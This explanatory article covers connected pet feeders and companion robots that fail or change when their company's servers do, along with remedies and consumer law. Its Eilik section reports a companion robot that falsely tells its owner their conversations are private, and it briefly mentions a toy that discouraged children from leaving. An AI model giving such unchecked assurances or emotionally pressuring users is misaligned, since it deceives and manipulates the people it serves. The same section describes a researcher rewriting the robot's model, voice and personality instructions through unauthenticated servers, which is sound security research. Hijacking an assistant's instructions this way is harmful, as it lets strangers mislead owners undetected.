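Appliances that people don't think of as friends can depend just as heavily on a server. Petlibro makes connected feeders, litter trays and water fountains for pets. In August 2026, its systems went down for many customers around the world. Owners reported that feeders skipped scheduled meals, according to the Hungarian news site 444, which cites The Verge. This mattered most to people who were away from home and couldn't fill a bowl by hand.

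Petlibro said that its feeders store schedules in their own memory and should follow them without an internet connection, but owners' experience suggested that they did not. The company acknowledged the fault and gradually restarted its servers, but many people still couldn't reconnect their feeders to the app after it had restored most of the system.

Petlibro's claim and the owners' complaints could both be true. A feeder might store the schedule but check with the server before releasing food, or need the server to set its clock. It might also work offline but get stuck when a server accepts its connection and doesn't respond. These are guesses, and the news report doesn't establish which feeders missed meals or why. If a feeder had stored the schedule but didn't follow it, the outage exposed a failure in the feeder as well as a loss of service.

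Before going on holiday, an owner can unplug the router and check whether the feeder still dispenses food. This test would catch a feeder that can't work offline, but not one that gets stuck waiting for a broken server. The manufacturer should test for that by making its own server respond slowly, incorrectly or not at all.

Owners had no reason to mistake the feeder's failure for a mood, and the effect on the cat was the same as it would have been if the feeder had a designed personality. Such a personality adds grief and confusion when a service ends, but it doesn't cause the product to stop working.

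### Changing Eilik's character from Beijing

Whoever runs a robot's server can also keep the robot working and change who it seems to be. Eilik and Eiliko are small desktop companion robots from the Chinese company Energize Lab. In October 2026 the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal published what he found when he bought one and examined its app. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* quotes his warning: "The brain isn't in the robot."

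Eilik sends its owner's speech to servers in Beijing, which transcribe it, generate a reply with the language model Qwen and convert the reply to speech. Some of these systems didn't check who was connecting to them. Azdoufal showed that a stranger could switch the robot to a different model, replace its voice and rewrite the instructions for its personality. He made one robot insist that the Earth was flat and another repeat an invented prejudice against people with green hair. The owner would have had no sign of the change except what the robot said.

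On a robot like this, personality traits are stable only as long as nobody changes a setting, and the company could do that as well as an intruder. It could make a shy robot chatty overnight, or make a robot that used to accept goodbyes start objecting to them. Miko presumably made its change this way when it stopped its toy from discouraging children who wanted to leave. Updates can improve a character, but parents who test a toy before Christmas can't be sure it will have the same personality in March.

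Azdoufal also found about 8.3 million conversations stored as readable text. The system analysed conversations every night to build household profiles with names, ages, addresses and family relationships. Almost 32,000 of the profiles related to children. He counted 103,956 household internet addresses for the Eiliko line alone. That is more than the roughly 74,500 robots registered to an account, so some homes probably appear more than once.

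When he asked the robot whether their conversations were confidential, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me. Your words stay just between us." A language model playing a loyal friend will readily produce this kind of reply because it suits the character. The reply was not based on any check of how the company stored data. Privacy questions need a fixed answer that someone at the company has checked against what the database stores.

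Energize Lab had not publicly addressed the findings when Cybernews reported them. The Verge had emailed ten company addresses and contacted employees on LinkedIn but received no substantive response. Separately, attackers broke into one of the company's servers in March 2026, but there was no evidence that they had tampered with the robots' software. Azdoufal advises owners not to tell the robots anything sensitive and to consider turning off cloud chat.

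### What would have helped Moxie's owners

Running basic functions on the robot itself would have helped most. Several people in the survey by Yang and colleagues suggested this, and one found it "insane" that developers had made a companion robot more or less simulate death. Even without open-ended conversation, Moxie could have told stored stories, danced and led a breathing exercise, much as Miko 3 now keeps its games and stories when parents switch off its chatbot. The developers of Familiar go further and run its AI on the robot. A talkative robot would need a more powerful and expensive computer to do this, or its conversation would be duller, but a child who is used to the robot would probably prefer dull conversation to none.

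A stated support period would let parents compare products before buying. Embodied's terms allowed it to stop the service at any time without notice, and few parents who spent $799 on a friend for their child can have expected that. But a company that closes after four years can't keep a five-year promise unless money has been set aside for it. If servers cost $5 a month for each robot, for example, running them for two years after a closure would cost $120 per robot, or 15% of Moxie's price. Adding this to the price might have reduced sales, but it would have been a more honest way to sell the robot.

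Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* recommends software escrow, in which a trusted third party holds a copy of the code and documentation and releases it if the company fails. OpenMoxie gave owners part of this, but only because Embodied's staff chose to write it while the company was collapsing. With escrow, schools and clinics could have relied on a contract. Most families would still have needed someone to run the software for them. Releasing the code might also make robots easier to attack if the company can't secure its own servers, as Energize Lab apparently couldn't. The robots must also be able to connect to a new server. Moxie could do that only after an update that owners had to install before the deadline, so a family travelling in January might have missed it. Companies could build this ability into a robot before it goes on sale.

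Deleting the data protects a family's privacy but also erases what made the robot theirs. Embodied said it would delete personal data when it dissolved, but that if someone bought the company, the buyer would receive the data and decide how to use it. The new owner ultimately started without it. Parents should have decided what happened to the data. A company could let them download the robot's memories before it deletes its own copy, so that they can load the file into whatever software comes next. Moxie Robots offered both export and deletion, but families can't use an exported file to restore a robot's memories unless other software can read it.

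In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) studied Embodied's announcements and owners' online reactions. They found that companies carefully plan how a robot joins a family but give far less attention to how it leaves. Without a planned ending, parents had to handle the emotional, technical and explanatory work themselves. The researchers recommend designing the farewell to help people detach.

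For a children's robot, that could mean telling parents first, with a firm date, and letting them decide whether and when the robot says goodbye. The robot could say that a company is turning off its computers and that the child did nothing wrong. It shouldn't say it is frightened, ask to stay or mention a subscription. Families could also keep the robot's body. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study in which 18 of 19 families kept a reading robot after their children had outgrown it, and some still charged it and displayed it at home. However, a planned farewell can't make up for a lost service, such as when a pet feeder stops working and its owner needs another way to feed the cat.

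### What the law requires

Embodied told owners that no law required a specific notice period. Yang and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that no jurisdiction had passed a right-to-repair law for companion robots. An ordinary repair law might not have helped Moxie's owners much, since spare parts can't replace a server.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to what they needed. From 11 December 2027, it will require makers of connected products to fix security flaws for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years, and to tell buyers when that period ends. A maker that is closing down must also warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users beforehand. The Act would apply to flaws like Eilik's in products sold in the EU after that date. But the support period concerns security, so a robot could receive every required update and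 still lose its ability to converse. The Act also sets no minimum notice period for the closure warning.

EU Directive 2019/771 on the sale of goods gives buyers a claim against the seller if a digital service that comes with a product stops too soon. If the contract provides for a continuous service, the seller is liable for at least two years after delivery. A family that bought its robot from a shop could therefore still claim against the shop after the manufacturer went bankrupt. A family that bought directly from the manufacturer would have to try to recover its money from the bankrupt company.

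Britain's product security rules, in force since April 2024, require manufacturers to publish how long they will provide security updates, but set no minimum period. In the United States, the federal children's online privacy rule (COPPA) lets parents have their child's data deleted and bars companies from keeping it longer than reasonably necessary. It would have given Moxie's families a say over the recordings of their children's conversations, but no right to continued service.
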